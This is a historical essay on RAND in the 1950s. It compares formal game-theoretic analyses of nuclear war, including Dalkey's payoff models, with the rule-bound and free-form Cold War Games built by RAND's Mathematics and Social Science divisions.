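# When formal game theory and free-form political-military gaming disagreed at RAND

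## RAND in the 1950s and its ways of studying conflict

In the early Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, was a leading centre for both formal game theory and political-military gaming, two ways of studying conflict between governments. Formal game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst lists each side's options, puts a number on every outcome and works out which choices are each side's best response to the others'. In political-military gaming, people play the parts of governments in a conflict, either under fixed rules or under referees who decide what each move leads to.

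In the mid-1950s, two RAND divisions built rival simulations of the Cold War, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs them from RAND's archives. The Mathematics Division's game ran on fixed rules, and its players went to nuclear war several times. The Social Science Division's game was free-form. Players could attempt any plausible move, referees judged what followed, and no player ever used a nuclear weapon.

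The disagreement at RAND consisted of two games that ended differently and a long argument among the staff about which kind of evidence to believe. People made the decisions in both games, so the contrast between them is not one of mathematics against human judgement. Formal game theory was a third approach, and its specialists reached answers about nuclear war that their own colleagues disputed. Nobody solved a mathematical model of a question and also ran a free-form game on the same question under matched conditions.

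### Who founded RAND and who paid for it

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, worried that his scientific advisers would go back to universities and industry once the fighting stopped. On 1 October 1945 he met the aircraft manufacturer Donald Douglas, two of Douglas's engineers and the MIT researcher Edward Bowles, and promised money for a permanent group of civilian researchers. Bessner (2013), in *The Night Watchman*, a study of the man who later ran RAND's Social Science Division, puts the sum at $1 million, while American Heritage's *Scientists At War* gives $10 million. Arnold thought a university unsuitable for secret work and government pay too low to attract good people, so he placed the group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Project RAND, short for "research and development", opened in March 1946.

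The arrangement lasted two years. Douglas came to suspect that housing the Air Force's advisers was losing his company aircraft contracts, and some of the advisers doubted that they could keep secrets from Douglas employees down the hall. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation gave it an interest-free loan of $100,000 and guaranteed another $300,000 in credit. The foundation raised the loan to $1 million in 1950 and eventually converted it into a grant.

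The Air Force remained RAND's main client, accounting for 75 percent or more of its work throughout the early Cold War, according to Bessner, although the Atomic Energy Commission also gave RAND contracts from 1949. The staff still had wide freedom to choose their problems. They liked to describe RAND as "a university without students", a phrase that Hounshell often found in their papers (*The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, 1997). But this freedom had limits, and in the early 1960s RAND dismissed the strategist Albert Wohlstetter for advising former colleagues at the Pentagon to oppose Air Force interests.

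### Substitutes for experiment

RAND's founders had seen scientists improve military tactics during the Second World War by studying records of real attacks. American Heritage gives an example from the British campaign against German submarines. Aircrews set their depth charges to explode a hundred feet down, the depth a submarine could reach if it spotted an aircraft two minutes before the attack. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues found in the combat data that pilots lost track of submarines that deep and nearly always missed them. The submarines that pilots could still locate had seen the aircraft late and were only about twenty-five feet down. Once crews set the charges for twenty-five feet, they did so much more damage that captured Germans believed the British had a new explosive.

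There was no such record for nuclear war. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs in 1945 on a country that had none, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. No two nuclear powers had fought each other, and a trial was impossible to arrange. John Williams, the head of RAND's Mathematics Division, had nevertheless held in 1947 that the art of war was "at least in part, amenable to scientific handling".

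His colleagues first put their hopes in systems analysis, which meant calculating the performance and cost of whole combinations of weapons, bases and tactics. The first large study compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs for an attack on the Soviet Union. Hounshell calls the result a debacle. The analysts had looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike and ignored how little fissile material the United States possessed. They had trouble choosing what to maximise, which RAND's staff came to call the "specification problem". After a second disappointment in 1951, they gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower questions.

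Gaming was another way to try to get around the missing data. When Olaf Helmer, a logician in the Mathematics Division, introduced the division's Cold War Game, he explained that war-gamers worked "as a substitute for experimentation". Since they could not drop bombs on armies and factories to see what happened, they set up a model that resembled the real situation and observed that instead. Helmer's colleague Alexander Mood had argued in a 1954 paper, as Emery recounts, that recent advances in mathematics had made war-gaming a method for problems previously left to expert judgement. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the model resembles reality. RAND's gamers had no nuclear war to check their models against, and the two divisions could not agree on what counted as a good likeness.

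### The people

Williams had trained as an astronomer and was RAND's fifth employee. He loved games, and in December 1947 he signed up John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, as a part-time consultant. In 1954 Williams published *The Compleat Strategyst*, a humorous primer on game theory. According to RAND's page on the book, few people outside specialist and mainly military research knew the subject at the time. Helmer had come to the United States as a refugee from Germany in 1936, with doctorates in mathematics and in logic. He and Mood, a statistician, were the main figures behind the mathematicians' Cold War Game. Norman Dalkey, also in the division, later worked with Helmer on methods for pooling expert opinion.

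Helmer also helped create the opposition. According to Bessner and American Heritage, he suggested to Williams early in RAND's life that military problems involved questions for economists and political scientists as well as engineers, and Williams persuaded RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, to found divisions for both. Hounshell, however, found no direct evidence for the common claim that social scientists owed their place at RAND to Williams's insistence. The surviving records suggest that they belonged from the start to RAND's Military Worth Section, which tried to measure what any weapon or action contributes to a war. The section soon split into Mathematics, Economics and Social Science.

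Hans Speier ran the Social Science Division from 1948 to 1960. He was a German sociologist who had left for New York in 1933 and analysed enemy propaganda for the US government during the Second World War. He had long regarded the use of natural-science methods on social life as "a fundamental failure", so he hired historians, philosophers and linguists as well as social scientists, preferring people who had worked in government. Herbert Goldhamer, who had taken part in the Korean War armistice talks, drafted the plan for the division's Cold War Game. Joseph Goldsen helped develop it and later promoted it at Yale and Princeton.

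Two of the best-known figures in the later argument belonged to neither division. Herman Kahn, a physicist in RAND's Physics Department, was an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate how likely an outcome is by running a chance process many times, and he had access to secret data on the effects of nuclear explosions. He drew on both in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which set out his thinking about how a country might survive a nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist, came to RAND later and worked in both traditions. In the preface to a new edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled hoping that some elementary theory would help both formal theorists and people with practical problems. In 1961, as a RAND consultant, he directed two free-form games about Berlin for senior officials.

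### Three methods applied to one small quarrel

Suppose two countries claim the same strait, and each can either send its fleet or hold back. In formal game theory, an analyst first gives each country a payoff for every outcome, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that country. Say that if only one country sends its fleet, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 2. If both send their fleets, they fight and each gets −10.

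An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. One country sending its fleet while the other holds back is an equilibrium here. The sender would drop from 3 to 2 by holding back, and the other country would drop from 0 to −10 by sending. The same holds with the countries reversed, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

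The quarrel over the strait is a non-zero-sum game, because both countries can lose at once and both do fairly well if they hold back. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in two-player poker. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) treated two-player zero-sum games most completely. Hounshell writes that RAND's early theorists saw a single massive nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union as a nearly perfect match for that simple case.

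A rule-bound game gives the same problem to two players at a board. On each turn, a player can move a fleet, build one or sign up an ally. Under a fixed table of results, the smaller fleet sinks when two meet, and the larger loses a third of its ships. The players may bluff, panic or get bored, none of which appears in the analyst's payoffs. But they can make only the moves the designer included, so they cannot propose sharing the strait's tolls if the rules contain no such move.

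In a free-form game, the team playing one government writes down its move, perhaps an offer to split toll revenue together with a quiet call-up of reservists. A referee decides whether that government could really do this, how much the other side finds out and what happens next, which might include a dock strike that neither government wanted. The other team then responds as it thinks its government would.

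The distinction is older than RAND. Bessner relates that in the 1870s the Prussian officers Jakob Meckel and Julius von Verdy du Vernois called for abolishing the rules in their army's war game, and that military writers afterwards spoke of "rigid" and "free" games. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) explains that free-form gaming is also called "political-military gaming" after its first and still most common use.

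*Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) sets out the standard objections to free-form and rule-bound games. Critics call free-form games unscientific because they cannot be repeated and yield no tangible findings. Rule-bound games are repeatable, but players usually cannot explore a promising branch that the designer failed to include. The RAND mathematician Robert Specht saw the same tension while his division was designing its game. Including more of the world made the game harder to repeat, but an easily repeated game left out too much.

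The methods also produce different kinds of results. Solving a model shows what follows from the options and payoffs its builder chose. A critic can dispute those choices but, if the mathematics is right, not that the conclusion follows from them. A rule-bound game rests on similar assumptions and adds the behaviour of particular players. In a free-form game, the referees judge what is plausible at every move, so an unsurprising course of events may reflect the world or only the referees' judgment.

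### Standing inside RAND

Bessner describes the social scientists as a marginal group in an organisation that prized numbers. Wohlstetter, who worked with the mathematicians and economists, later recalled that the social scientists "weren't in the mainstream of RAND". Until 1957 the social scientists' division had its offices in Washington, across the country from the rest of RAND. When Speier went to Santa Monica to complain about his budget, a senior manager told him that nobody there cared what the Washington office thought. Speier once wrote to Collbohm that he could not discuss other divisions' criticism of his own division's research, for "lack of experiences worth talking about". American Heritage, by contrast, describes RAND, at least in 1947, as having almost no hierarchy or separation among disciplines.

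Speier was partly responsible for the Social Science division's isolation, since he made little room for quantitative researchers. The isolation did not show in the early budgets, and in the first half of 1949, according to Hounshell, Social Science received 11 percent of RAND's research budget, compared with 12 percent for Mathematics and 6 percent for Economics. Nathan Leites's *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), one of the division's books, inspired people across RAND. It set out the rules that, in Leites's reading of Lenin and Stalin, governed Soviet conduct, and every staff member from the 1950s whom Hounshell met in four years of research praised it. Bessner's picture of isolation draws heavily on Speier's papers and on interviews from decades later. It probably describes how RAND saw the division's methods better than how it saw the division's knowledge of the Soviet Union.

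The mathematicians' position was less secure than the quarrel suggests. During the 1950s the Economics Department overtook them in reputation, and its head, Charles Hitch, found game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. In *Roundtable 10-18* (2018), by Jervis, Davis and colleagues, James Davis groups Kahn and Hitch as wanting formal solutions, in contrast to Speier. This is right about their general temperaments but misleading about who believed in game theory.

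Speier thought game theory useful, and called its results nonsense only when analysts relied on them alone, without the history and politics behind a decision. He and Goldhamer chose a game as their remedy. In a later article, *Organizing Complexity*, Bessner points out that researchers across RAND were already using games, and concludes that the social scientists took their method partly from the colleagues they were arguing against.

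## What formal game theory could say about nuclear war

Speier complained that game theory produced nonsense when analysts relied on it alone. His complaint was weakest where two sides had strictly opposed interests, because there the theory gave exact advice, as a children's game can show.

### The safe mix in a matching game

*Game Theory*, a draft chapter by Kahn and Irwin Mann (1957) for a book on military planning, begins with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first player wins a dollar if the choices match and loses a dollar if they differ. Kahn and Mann then change the payments so that the first player wins $2 on two heads, wins nothing on two tails and loses $1 on a mismatch. Whatever one player wins the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

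Suppose we choose heads with probability p. If the opponent chooses heads, we win $2 with probability p and lose $1 the rest of the time, which averages 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. If the opponent chooses tails, we lose $1 with probability p and otherwise break even, which averages −p. An opponent who has worked out p will pick whichever is worse for us, which is heads when p is below 1/4 and tails when p is above 1/4. Our worst average loss is therefore smallest where the two averages are equal. Setting 3p − 1 = −p gives p = 1/4, and we lose 25 cents a round on average, whatever the opponent does.

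The opponent can make the same calculation and find that choosing heads one time in four guarantees an average gain of 25 cents. The two guarantees match, so the pair of mixes is an equilibrium. Such a pair exists in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices. We could even tell the opponent our mix, as long as we hid each choice, for instance by letting a random device make it.

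A safe strategy may not profit from an opponent's mistakes. If the opponent carelessly chooses heads half the time, we could win an average of 50 cents a round by always choosing heads. The safe mix would still lose an average of 25 cents, because its average result is the same against every opponent. However, a sudden run of heads from us might prompt the opponent to look for a better strategy. Kahn and Mann noted that in most games a safe player gives up only part of the power to punish mistakes, rather than all of it, as in this game.

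The advice also depends on what the players want. Suppose the payments stay the same, but each player starts with $2 and tries to bankrupt the other instead of winning the most per round. If both keep to the old mix, we go broke first about 82% of the time. The opponent can do better still by choosing tails on nearly every round. Against tails, we lose $1 if we choose heads and break even if we choose tails, so we have to answer with tails. Once in a while the opponent switches to heads, and we lose $1 unless we happen to switch on the same round. Kahn and Mann concluded that we have no chance at all of ruining a smart opponent in this version, although the original game was only mildly unfair to us.

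### The military games that RAND solved

Kahn and Mann applied the same reasoning to an air raid. We have two-thirds of our planes on one airfield and a third on another, and two defensive missiles that never miss. The enemy sends two bombers, and any bomber that gets through destroys the field it attacks. Posting both missiles at the larger field saves at least two-thirds of the planes, but choosing where to post them at random can save more on average. If we post both at the larger field with probability 4/7, one at each field with probability 2/7, and both at the smaller field with probability 1/7, we save an average of five-sevenths of the planes, however the enemy divides the bombers.

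Guarding only the smaller field has to remain an option, even though it looks silly, because if we rule it out the enemy can send both bombers there every time, and our average falls back to two-thirds. Still, randomising gains only about five percentage points. Kahn and Mann thought it might be best to drop the randomised plan and defend the larger field if the assumptions could be wrong or the enemy might see where the missiles stood.

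Game theorists at RAND also liked to study duels. Two duellists walk towards each other with one bullet each, and their accuracy rises steadily from zero at the start to certainty when they meet. If each can hear the other's shot, a duellist who fires and misses will die, because the other can wait until they meet to shoot. Both should fire at the halfway point, because a duellist who fires earlier will probably miss, and one who waits longer gives the other a better than even shot.

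If the guns are silent, always firing at the halfway point is a mistake. Suppose our opponent does this and we fire when our chance of a hit is two in five. We kill the opponent two times in five. If we miss, the opponent hears nothing and still fires at the halfway point, with an even chance of a hit, so overall we die three times in ten. The odds are four to three in our favour. The best plan is never to fire in the first third of the walk, and then to pick the moment at random, with early moments much likelier than late ones.

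RAND's mathematicians applied this framework to real weapons. In *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, Bellman and Blackwell (1949) studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires back intermittently. Later duels concerned when to launch missiles, and *A Game Solution to a Missile Launching Scheduling Problem* dealt with bases that might be attacked before they had fired all their missiles. In *Optimal Altitude for Antimissile Detonations*, Kitchen (1962) asked at what heights an attacker should detonate an incoming warhead and a defender should detonate the warhead sent to stop it. The answer depended on how much damage the attacker's warhead does at each height and how often the defender's weapon kills. The two sides would normally hide these facts from each other, so the solution could depend on numbers that neither commander fully had.

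The air-war games were the most ambitious. In each strike of a campaign, both commanders divide their aircraft among attacks on the enemy's air force, defence against such attacks, and support for troops on the ground. Only ground support counts directly towards the payoff. *A Tactical Air Game* (Fulkerson and Johnson, 1957) solves a version in which both sides lose aircraft at the same rates, for campaigns of fixed and unlimited length. *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (Berkovitz and Dresher, 1959) works out the best allocations for a version with all three tasks and discusses what they might mean for war-gaming.

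*Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War*, published in *Operations Research*, analyses a harder case. Bombers can attack the enemy's air force, fighters can defend against such attacks, and both can support ground troops. In the last strikes, each side should put everything into ground support, because destroying an enemy aircraft helps only in later strikes, and few or no strikes remain. In the early strikes, both sides should randomise their allocations. A single play of a war game could therefore show at most one of the allocations that the best strategy chooses among at random, and an umpire who saw a commander lose with it could not tell whether the plan was bad or the commander was unlucky.

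Leonard Berkovitz's *The implications of some game-theoretic analyses for war gaming* (1960) used solved air-war models to examine whether gaming is a suitable way to find the best strategies. This was one of the few cases where RAND could check a game against a known solution, and it could do so only because the models were zero-sum and concerned tactics.

This line of work continued. *Two Models for Optimal Allocation of Aircraft Sorties* (Bracken, Falk and Karr, 1975) still treated the division of aircraft among missions as a zero-sum game over several periods, but added ground forces. At RAND, Mesic and Hamilton (2004) used a two-player game to study how an enemy might react to attacks on its air defences.

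### Why the enthusiasm faded

Formal game theory did not tell anyone how to fight or avoid a general nuclear war. Norman Dalkey, who gave a talk on simulation at the Institute for Defense Analyses in January 1964, looked back on RAND's experience with the theory in *Games and Simulations* (1964). RAND had put a large effort into game theory in its early days. It was the first model that seemed suited to situations partly under an opponent's control. In zero-sum games, it also gave commanders a safe strategy they valued, one that needed no cooperation from the enemy and could only gain from the enemy's mistakes.

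The initial enthusiasm "died down rather quickly", partly because games with interesting military content were extremely hard to solve, even when each side had only a few variables to set. Nobody found a powerful general method of computing the best strategies, and a game in which both sides had to divide their forces between attack and defence seemed hopeless even with the best computers. According to Dalkey, for example, analysts played the air-war game first on an analogue computer and then on an IBM 701 digital machine, where they ran a large sample of strategies for each side and picked out the good ones by inspection. Only a simplified form of the game was ever solved exactly, and the solution is in *Games of Strategy* (Dresher 1961), a textbook by a RAND mathematician.

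The other, conceptual cause was that military games, apart from battles and tactical engagements, are generally not zero-sum, and both sides can lose disastrously in a general nuclear war. The available theory of non-zero-sum games usually required some form of cooperation between the players, which Dalkey thought out of place in war. Kahn and Mann had met the same limit seven years earlier. They valued the theory more for its insight and vocabulary than for its numbers, and they warned that even a two-player game is no longer a purely mathematical problem once it is not zero-sum. Treating it properly might take economics, politics, psychology, salesmanship and history, which usually meant that a scientific treatment was impossible. Although Kahn and Mann supported game theory, their view on this point was close to Speier's.

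According to Dalkey, military work on game theory dwindled to very little. In 1964 he tried to revive it, beginning with the argument that had done the most to make the theory look useless.

### Why both sides attack cities

Analysts commonly called the two sides Blue and Red and gave each two options: a counterforce attack, aimed mostly at the other side's weapons, or a countervalue attack, aimed mostly at its cities and whatever else it most values. Each side has a critical level of damage beyond which it has in effect lost the war, whatever happens to the other. Analysts defined this level in different ways, such as the point at which a country could not recover within a reasonable time or would become a second-rate power.

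Dalkey assumed that neither side could protect itself by attacking the other's weapons. Even if Blue used nearly all its force against Red's missiles, enough of them would survive to push Blue past its critical level. He gave that outcome a value of minus infinity, and used W for the position of a side that ruined the other and escaped fairly lightly.

| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
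|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks weapons | Blue 0, Red 0 | Blue −∞, Red W |
| Blue attacks cities | Blue W, Red −∞ | Blue −∞, Red −∞ |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue gets W by attacking cities and 0 by attacking weapons, so cities are better. If Red attacks cities, Blue is ruined either way and loses nothing by attacking cities too. Attacking cities is therefore never worse for Blue and sometimes better, so in game theory it dominates attacking weapons. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for Red. Both attack cities and both are destroyed, although both would have preferred the top left-hand box.

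The second half of the reasoning about Blue is weak. A Blue leader who knows that Red is attacking cities has no reason in this table to strike back at Red's cities, because Blue's payoff is minus infinity either way. The box in which Blue attacks weapons while Red attacks cities is therefore also an equilibrium, since Red would do worse by switching. Mutual destruction follows from the further principle that a player should not pass up an option that might help and cannot hurt.

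Some analysts concluded from tables like this that nuclear war was irrational and therefore unlikely, while others concluded that it would almost certainly destroy both countries if it came. Dalkey did not think the second conclusion was necessarily bad for deterrence, but it gave leaders no guidance if deterrence failed.

### A payoff with a stable point

To fix this, Dalkey changed the payoffs and kept the rest of the theory. In the table, a country is indifferent to damage up to the critical level and infinitely distressed beyond it. He reasoned that people who take the critical level seriously should grow more concerned as they approach it. A government might trade one of its own cities for one of the enemy's early in a war, but not when it is a few cities short of collapse. He called this the assumption of increasing concern. The assumption also suits a government that does not know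 exactly where its critical level is, because each further loss raises the chance that it has already passed that level.

Dalkey's *Solvable Nuclear War Models* (1964) turns the idea into a formula:

Blue's payoff = damage to Red − damage to Blue − A / (C − damage to Blue)

C is Blue's critical level, and the constant A sets the strength of the concern. Red's payoff is the same with the sides reversed. In Dalkey's example, C is 100 targets and A is 1,000. The last term then subtracts 10 from Blue's payoff when Blue has lost nothing, 20 when it has lost 50 targets, 100 when it has lost 90, and 1,000 when it has lost 99. At 100 the penalty becomes infinite, so the sudden drop in the table remains, but the penalty now grows as losses approach that level.

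He tested the formula on a deliberately simple war. Each side has 150 missiles, all of one type, and both attack at the same moment. A missile always destroys a city target but destroys an enemy missile only one time in five. If Blue aims everything at Red's missiles, 120 of Red's missiles survive, more than enough to ruin Blue. The basic predicament is the same as in the two-by-two table, except that each side can now split its force in any proportion.

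Dalkey found a single equilibrium, or stable point, at which each side uses 37.5% of its missiles for counterforce and the rest for attacks on cities. Each side loses 87 targets, which is below the critical 100. He found the point by inspecting a grid of possible allocations. The exact equation in his appendix gives about 37.1%.

Simple arithmetic shows why the sides stop there. When Blue moves one missile from Red's cities to Red's missiles, it gives up one certain city target for a one-in-five chance of destroying a missile that had about a 0.63 chance of heading for one of Blue's cities. On average, the switch saves Blue about an eighth of a target. If Blue values its own targets and Red's equally, the switch is never worthwhile. But near the critical level, the last term in the formula makes each of Blue's targets worth roughly seven or eight of Red's, so the eighth of a target saved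 is worth about as much as the Red target given up.

Removing the last term confirms that it produces the result. The game then becomes zero-sum, because each side's payoff is just the difference in damage. Dalkey found that this game has either no stable point or one at which both sides suffer unacceptable damage. With the numbers in his example, each side does best by aiming all 150 missiles at cities, and both are ruined.

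The result also holds for unequal forces, provided each side's missiles have some chance of destroying the other's. In Dalkey's equations, doubling that chance to 0.4 lowered the damage to about 81 targets and made departing from the stable point worse for either side. Dalkey thought the analysis also largely applied to a war in which both sides first attack weapons and hold back the rest of their forces as a threat to cities. The calculated damage would then be the damage each side could still inflict, and leaders could stop before inflicting it.

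Even in this stable arrangement, each country loses 87 of the 100 targets whose loss would finish it. If both attacked only weapons, neither would lose any city targets, but each could then gain by turning some missiles on cities, so that arrangement is not stable. The 13-target margin depends on A, a number Dalkey chose more or less arbitrarily. Setting A at 100 instead of 1,000 in his equation raises the losses to about 96.

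### Choosing between payoffs

Dalkey applied one method to one strategic predicament with two sets of payoffs. With the usual payoffs, war destroyed both sides, but with his own it could stop short of that. Each answer follows from its payoffs, so the disagreement was about what leaders would care about as their countries approached ruin.

Dalkey thought there was enough writing on military policy to support the rough idea of a critical level. He admitted that he could not show from this writing whether concern rises as a country nears that level, particularly for the Soviet leadership. Some of the literature even suggested a doctrine of decreasing concern, on which one or two more lost cities hardly matter when "you are almost dead". Dalkey conceded that, put into words, this doctrine made as much sense as his own assumption that concern rises.

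Dalkey rejected the assumption that concern falls as damage rises because it implies that both sides can come out ahead by moving to a point where both have suffered more, even one where both are past the critical level. He thought this was absurd for an armed conflict, though perhaps not for a natural disaster. It is reasonable to suspect an assumption with absurd consequences, but this means he chose his payoffs partly by looking at the answers they gave. His answer therefore can't be independent evidence that a nuclear war would stay limited. Dalkey came close to saying so himself when he described his function as probably a vast oversimplification of national aims and asked for a great deal more study before anyone took the analysis too seriously.

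The choice of payoff mattered less in a larger test. Dalkey's *Families of Models* (1965) reports runs of a fuller war game with bombers, missiles and air defences, the simplest in a chain of three increasingly detailed models. The computer simulated about 28,000 wars between sample plans for Blue and Red. In the case described, which used invented figures, the payoffs based on simple difference in damage and on increasing concern led to almost the same plans. Those plans were not especially restrained. Blue sent 60 percent of its missiles and all its bombers against cities, neither side aimed any missiles at the other's missiles, and each lost more than 270 city targets.

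He added that the agreement holds only short of the most extreme levels of damage. This is a large exception, because he had reported a year earlier that war games played with the forces the United States and the Soviet Union then had tended to end in catastrophic damage to both sides. The payoffs therefore matter most in the kind of war that people especially wanted the theory to explain.

Dalkey's fuller model was too complicated to solve exactly, and he told the NATO conference for which he wrote the paper that there was still no satisfactory criterion for solving a non-zero-sum game as hostile as nuclear war. His computer mainly discarded plans that were worse than some other plan no matter what the enemy did. He treated any conclusion from such a model as a hypothesis to be tested against more detailed simulations.

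## The two Cold War games played at RAND

About ten years before Norman Dalkey simulated his 28,000 wars on a computer, his division had tried to study the Cold War using human players. Dalkey's program could only compare plans that an analyst had already written. People can bargain, bluff and change sides, so Olaf Helmer and Alexander Mood hoped that a game played by people would show how a strategy fared against governments with their own aims.

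### The mathematicians' game

Helmer and Mood developed the game with J. O'Connell, and RAND staff had played early versions by May 1954. O'Connell described it as an attempt to find "a new research tool in political science" by applying war-gaming techniques to international politics. They played it in RAND's Systems Research Laboratory, which ran experiments on groups of people working together. The laboratory's staff and the mathematicians hoped to use the game one day to test real Cold War strategies.

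*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* quotes a draft speech in which Helmer explained how such a test would work. The player responsible for the United States follows an overall strategy set in advance, while the other players imitate as closely as they can how other countries would react. What happens to the American player is a forecast of what the strategy would do for the United States.

The game's forecast can be no better than its imitation of the real situation. Helmer compared a player to an analogue computer, which solved a problem by physically imitating it, for instance with an electrical circuit whose voltages varied like the quantity under study. The game presents the player with certain stimuli, and the player responds with a strategic decision. Helmer argued that if the setting is enough like the real one, the decision will be like the one a real government would make.

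This leaves a political expert little to do once play begins. In a memo to John Williams of January 1955, Helmer wanted experts to help set up the model and supply its data, but not to play or to use their intuition while it ran. Anything the designers knew about French politics, for example, had to be in the rules before anyone moved. Helmer knew this would be hard. According to the minutes of a RAND committee meeting in May 1954, he had admitted that political science was not much good at prediction.

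The game grew out of his interest at that meeting in how production and trade affect military strength and alliances. It had nineteen countries. The designers first thought of giving each country its own player, but then had each player represent a "power focus" so that a few people could jointly manage all nineteen. Every country had a simple economy with five commodities, and players shifted resources and negotiated trade. They could form alliances, gain control of more countries, and use underground organisations to sabotage an enemy's forces, start strikes or try to overthrow its government. The military rules covered foreign bases, peacetime deployments, and conventional and atomic war. A full game took two weeks.

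Players had plenty of moves, but the rules fixed what each move could do. No rule covered a weapon fired by accident or without orders.

The laboratory's staff and the mathematicians disagreed about the equipment. The staff objected that chips on a board would make the exercise "just a game" and lead players to fuss over their chips instead of following a long-range strategy. The mathematicians tried a round with chips and liked it. The two groups settled on a more complicated console, with chips and pegs on a pegboard.

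The mathematicians and the laboratory also disagreed about secrecy. The mathematicians always played in the open, and players could see as much of their rivals' boards and forces as the layout of the room allowed. The laboratory thought this destroyed any realism. Open play also left the referees no way to control who knew what.

RAND recorded the whole two-week game, but Emery found that it no longer had a machine that could play the 1954 recordings. Historians' knowledge of the play comes from minutes, memos and drafts.

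### Hydrogen bombs by the table

The rules turned a hydrogen-bomb attack into percentages. Emery reproduces the table from RAND's 1955 instructions for making military moves:

| Level | When it applies | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker has not been hit earlier that year, and the target was not hit last year | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
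| 3 | All cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

In every case, a quarter of the target's "effective population" also went into emergency service the following year. If a country was attacked more than once in a year, the players applied only the largest losses.

The archive has no further discussion of the table, and the table's three levels are hard to interpret. Level 2 seems to replace level 1 when the attacker has already been hit or the target was hit the year before. Level 3 may be a heavier attack that does the same damage whoever strikes first.

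If so, the country that struck first had an advantage. A country that attacked without warning destroyed half of its rival's capital and 30 percent of the rival's forces. The rival, already hit that year, could destroy only 30 percent of the attacker's capital and 15 percent of the attacker's forces in return. This makes some sense, since a surprise attack might catch bombers on the ground. But the players knew the exact size of the advantage before anyone attacked, which no real government could know.

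In one early game, described in the minutes of 17 May 1954, the American and Soviet players used hydrogen bombs among their first moves. The third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both the United States and the Soviet Union.

The numbers in this example are invented, because the passages Emery quotes from the minutes give no figures for this game and the table dates from the following year. Suppose each superpower starts with 100 units each of capital, population and forces, and the third player has 60, 60 and 80. The superpowers bomb each other simultaneously, so both attacks count as level 1. Each superpower's population falls to 70, and a quarter of the survivors go into emergency service, which leaves 52.5 for other work.

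| | Capital | Population free for other work | Forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each superpower before the exchange | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Each superpower in the following year | 50 | 52.5 | 70 |
| Third player throughout | 60 | 60 | 80 |

The third player was the weakest of the three on every count and is now the strongest, although it has gained nothing and attacked nobody. It can attack one superpower with a larger force, add what it captures to its own resources, and then attack the other. Neither superpower can safely use everything it has to stop the third player, because each still has the other to fear.

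In a two-player zero-sum game, the case that RAND's theorists understood best, there is no third player to profit from the damage the two do to each other. With more players, two who think only about each other may correctly judge how a surprise attack would turn out between them and still lose the game.

The final round began in the present and ended in atomic war after about two years of game time, during which the players could trade, plot and make alliances. Emery writes that the game went nuclear "multiple times", but the article describes only this case and the round with the Middle East, in which war came almost at once. Players in this game were willing to cross the nuclear threshold, but there is too little evidence to say how often they would do so, and the surviving papers do not explain why they did.

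### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt thought the design of the mathematicians' game was ridiculous and built their own. They defiantly gave it the same name, and staff shortened both to "COW". Helmer's January 1955 memo is in RAND's archive under the heading "The Bovine Quadrupled".

According to Bessner, the social scientists' game also drew on the ideas of the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who taught Speier in Germany in the 1920s and Goldhamer in London in the 1930s. Mannheim thought that lectures could not teach politics. He proposed a seminar in which students would react to current events and work out what a politician could do to reach a given goal. Bessner's case for this influence is an inference from the personal links and the close resemblance between the seminar and the game. Speier and Goldhamer did not know that the German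 and Japanese militaries had played political games in the 1930s and 1940s.

In 1954 Goldhamer drafted a plan for a slow game that would give players time to argue about the questions it raised, rather than one for testing Cold War strategies quickly and effectively. Having to make intuitive decisions on concrete matters, and then defend them, would push players to state more clearly how politics works.

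The game's designers, Goldhamer and Speier, later claimed more for it. Their *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959) discussed three benefits: the game taught its players, pointed to problems for further research, and tested strategy "prior to the test made by history itself". By then they wanted their game to do much of what Helmer had wanted his to do.

### How a move worked

Andrew Marshall and Paul Kecskemeti wrote the rules, which Emery prints in full. Players acted for the top executive of a government. "Nature" players supplied events that no government controlled, and referees ran the game.

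A player wrote down a move, dated it and gave it to a referee, specifying who should and should not learn of it. The printed rules made a report on the move's reasons and expected results optional unless the referee demanded one. Bessner, however, writes that players had to justify every move in writing, and he thinks this prevented outrageous decisions.

The referee then decided whether the move was feasible, and only feasible moves entered the record. Players could do only what the executive they represented was free to do, mainly within the law. They could not use weapons their country did not have, and the referee could reject a move that was unreasonable given the country's past decisions. A player could dispute the ruling, but then had to change the move or pass.

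The other players had a set time to respond. Each told the referee roughly what they meant to do and when, and the referee chose who moved next. A player who wanted to pass might have to explain why, and the referee might suggest reasons to act. Nature players took turns under the same rules as government players. Informal talk between players did not count as a move, but a conference between governments did.

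Since moves were secret, the referees decided what the other teams found out. They could pass on a whole move, leak part of it or plant a false account. They also ruled on how foreign publics or particular groups would react. The Nature players might introduce a new technology, a famine, a riot or the death of an important person. Goldhamer thought the game needed Nature because otherwise only governments would make anything happen.

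No printed rule banned nuclear weapons. A team whose country had them could propose using them, and the referees would judge that move like any other.

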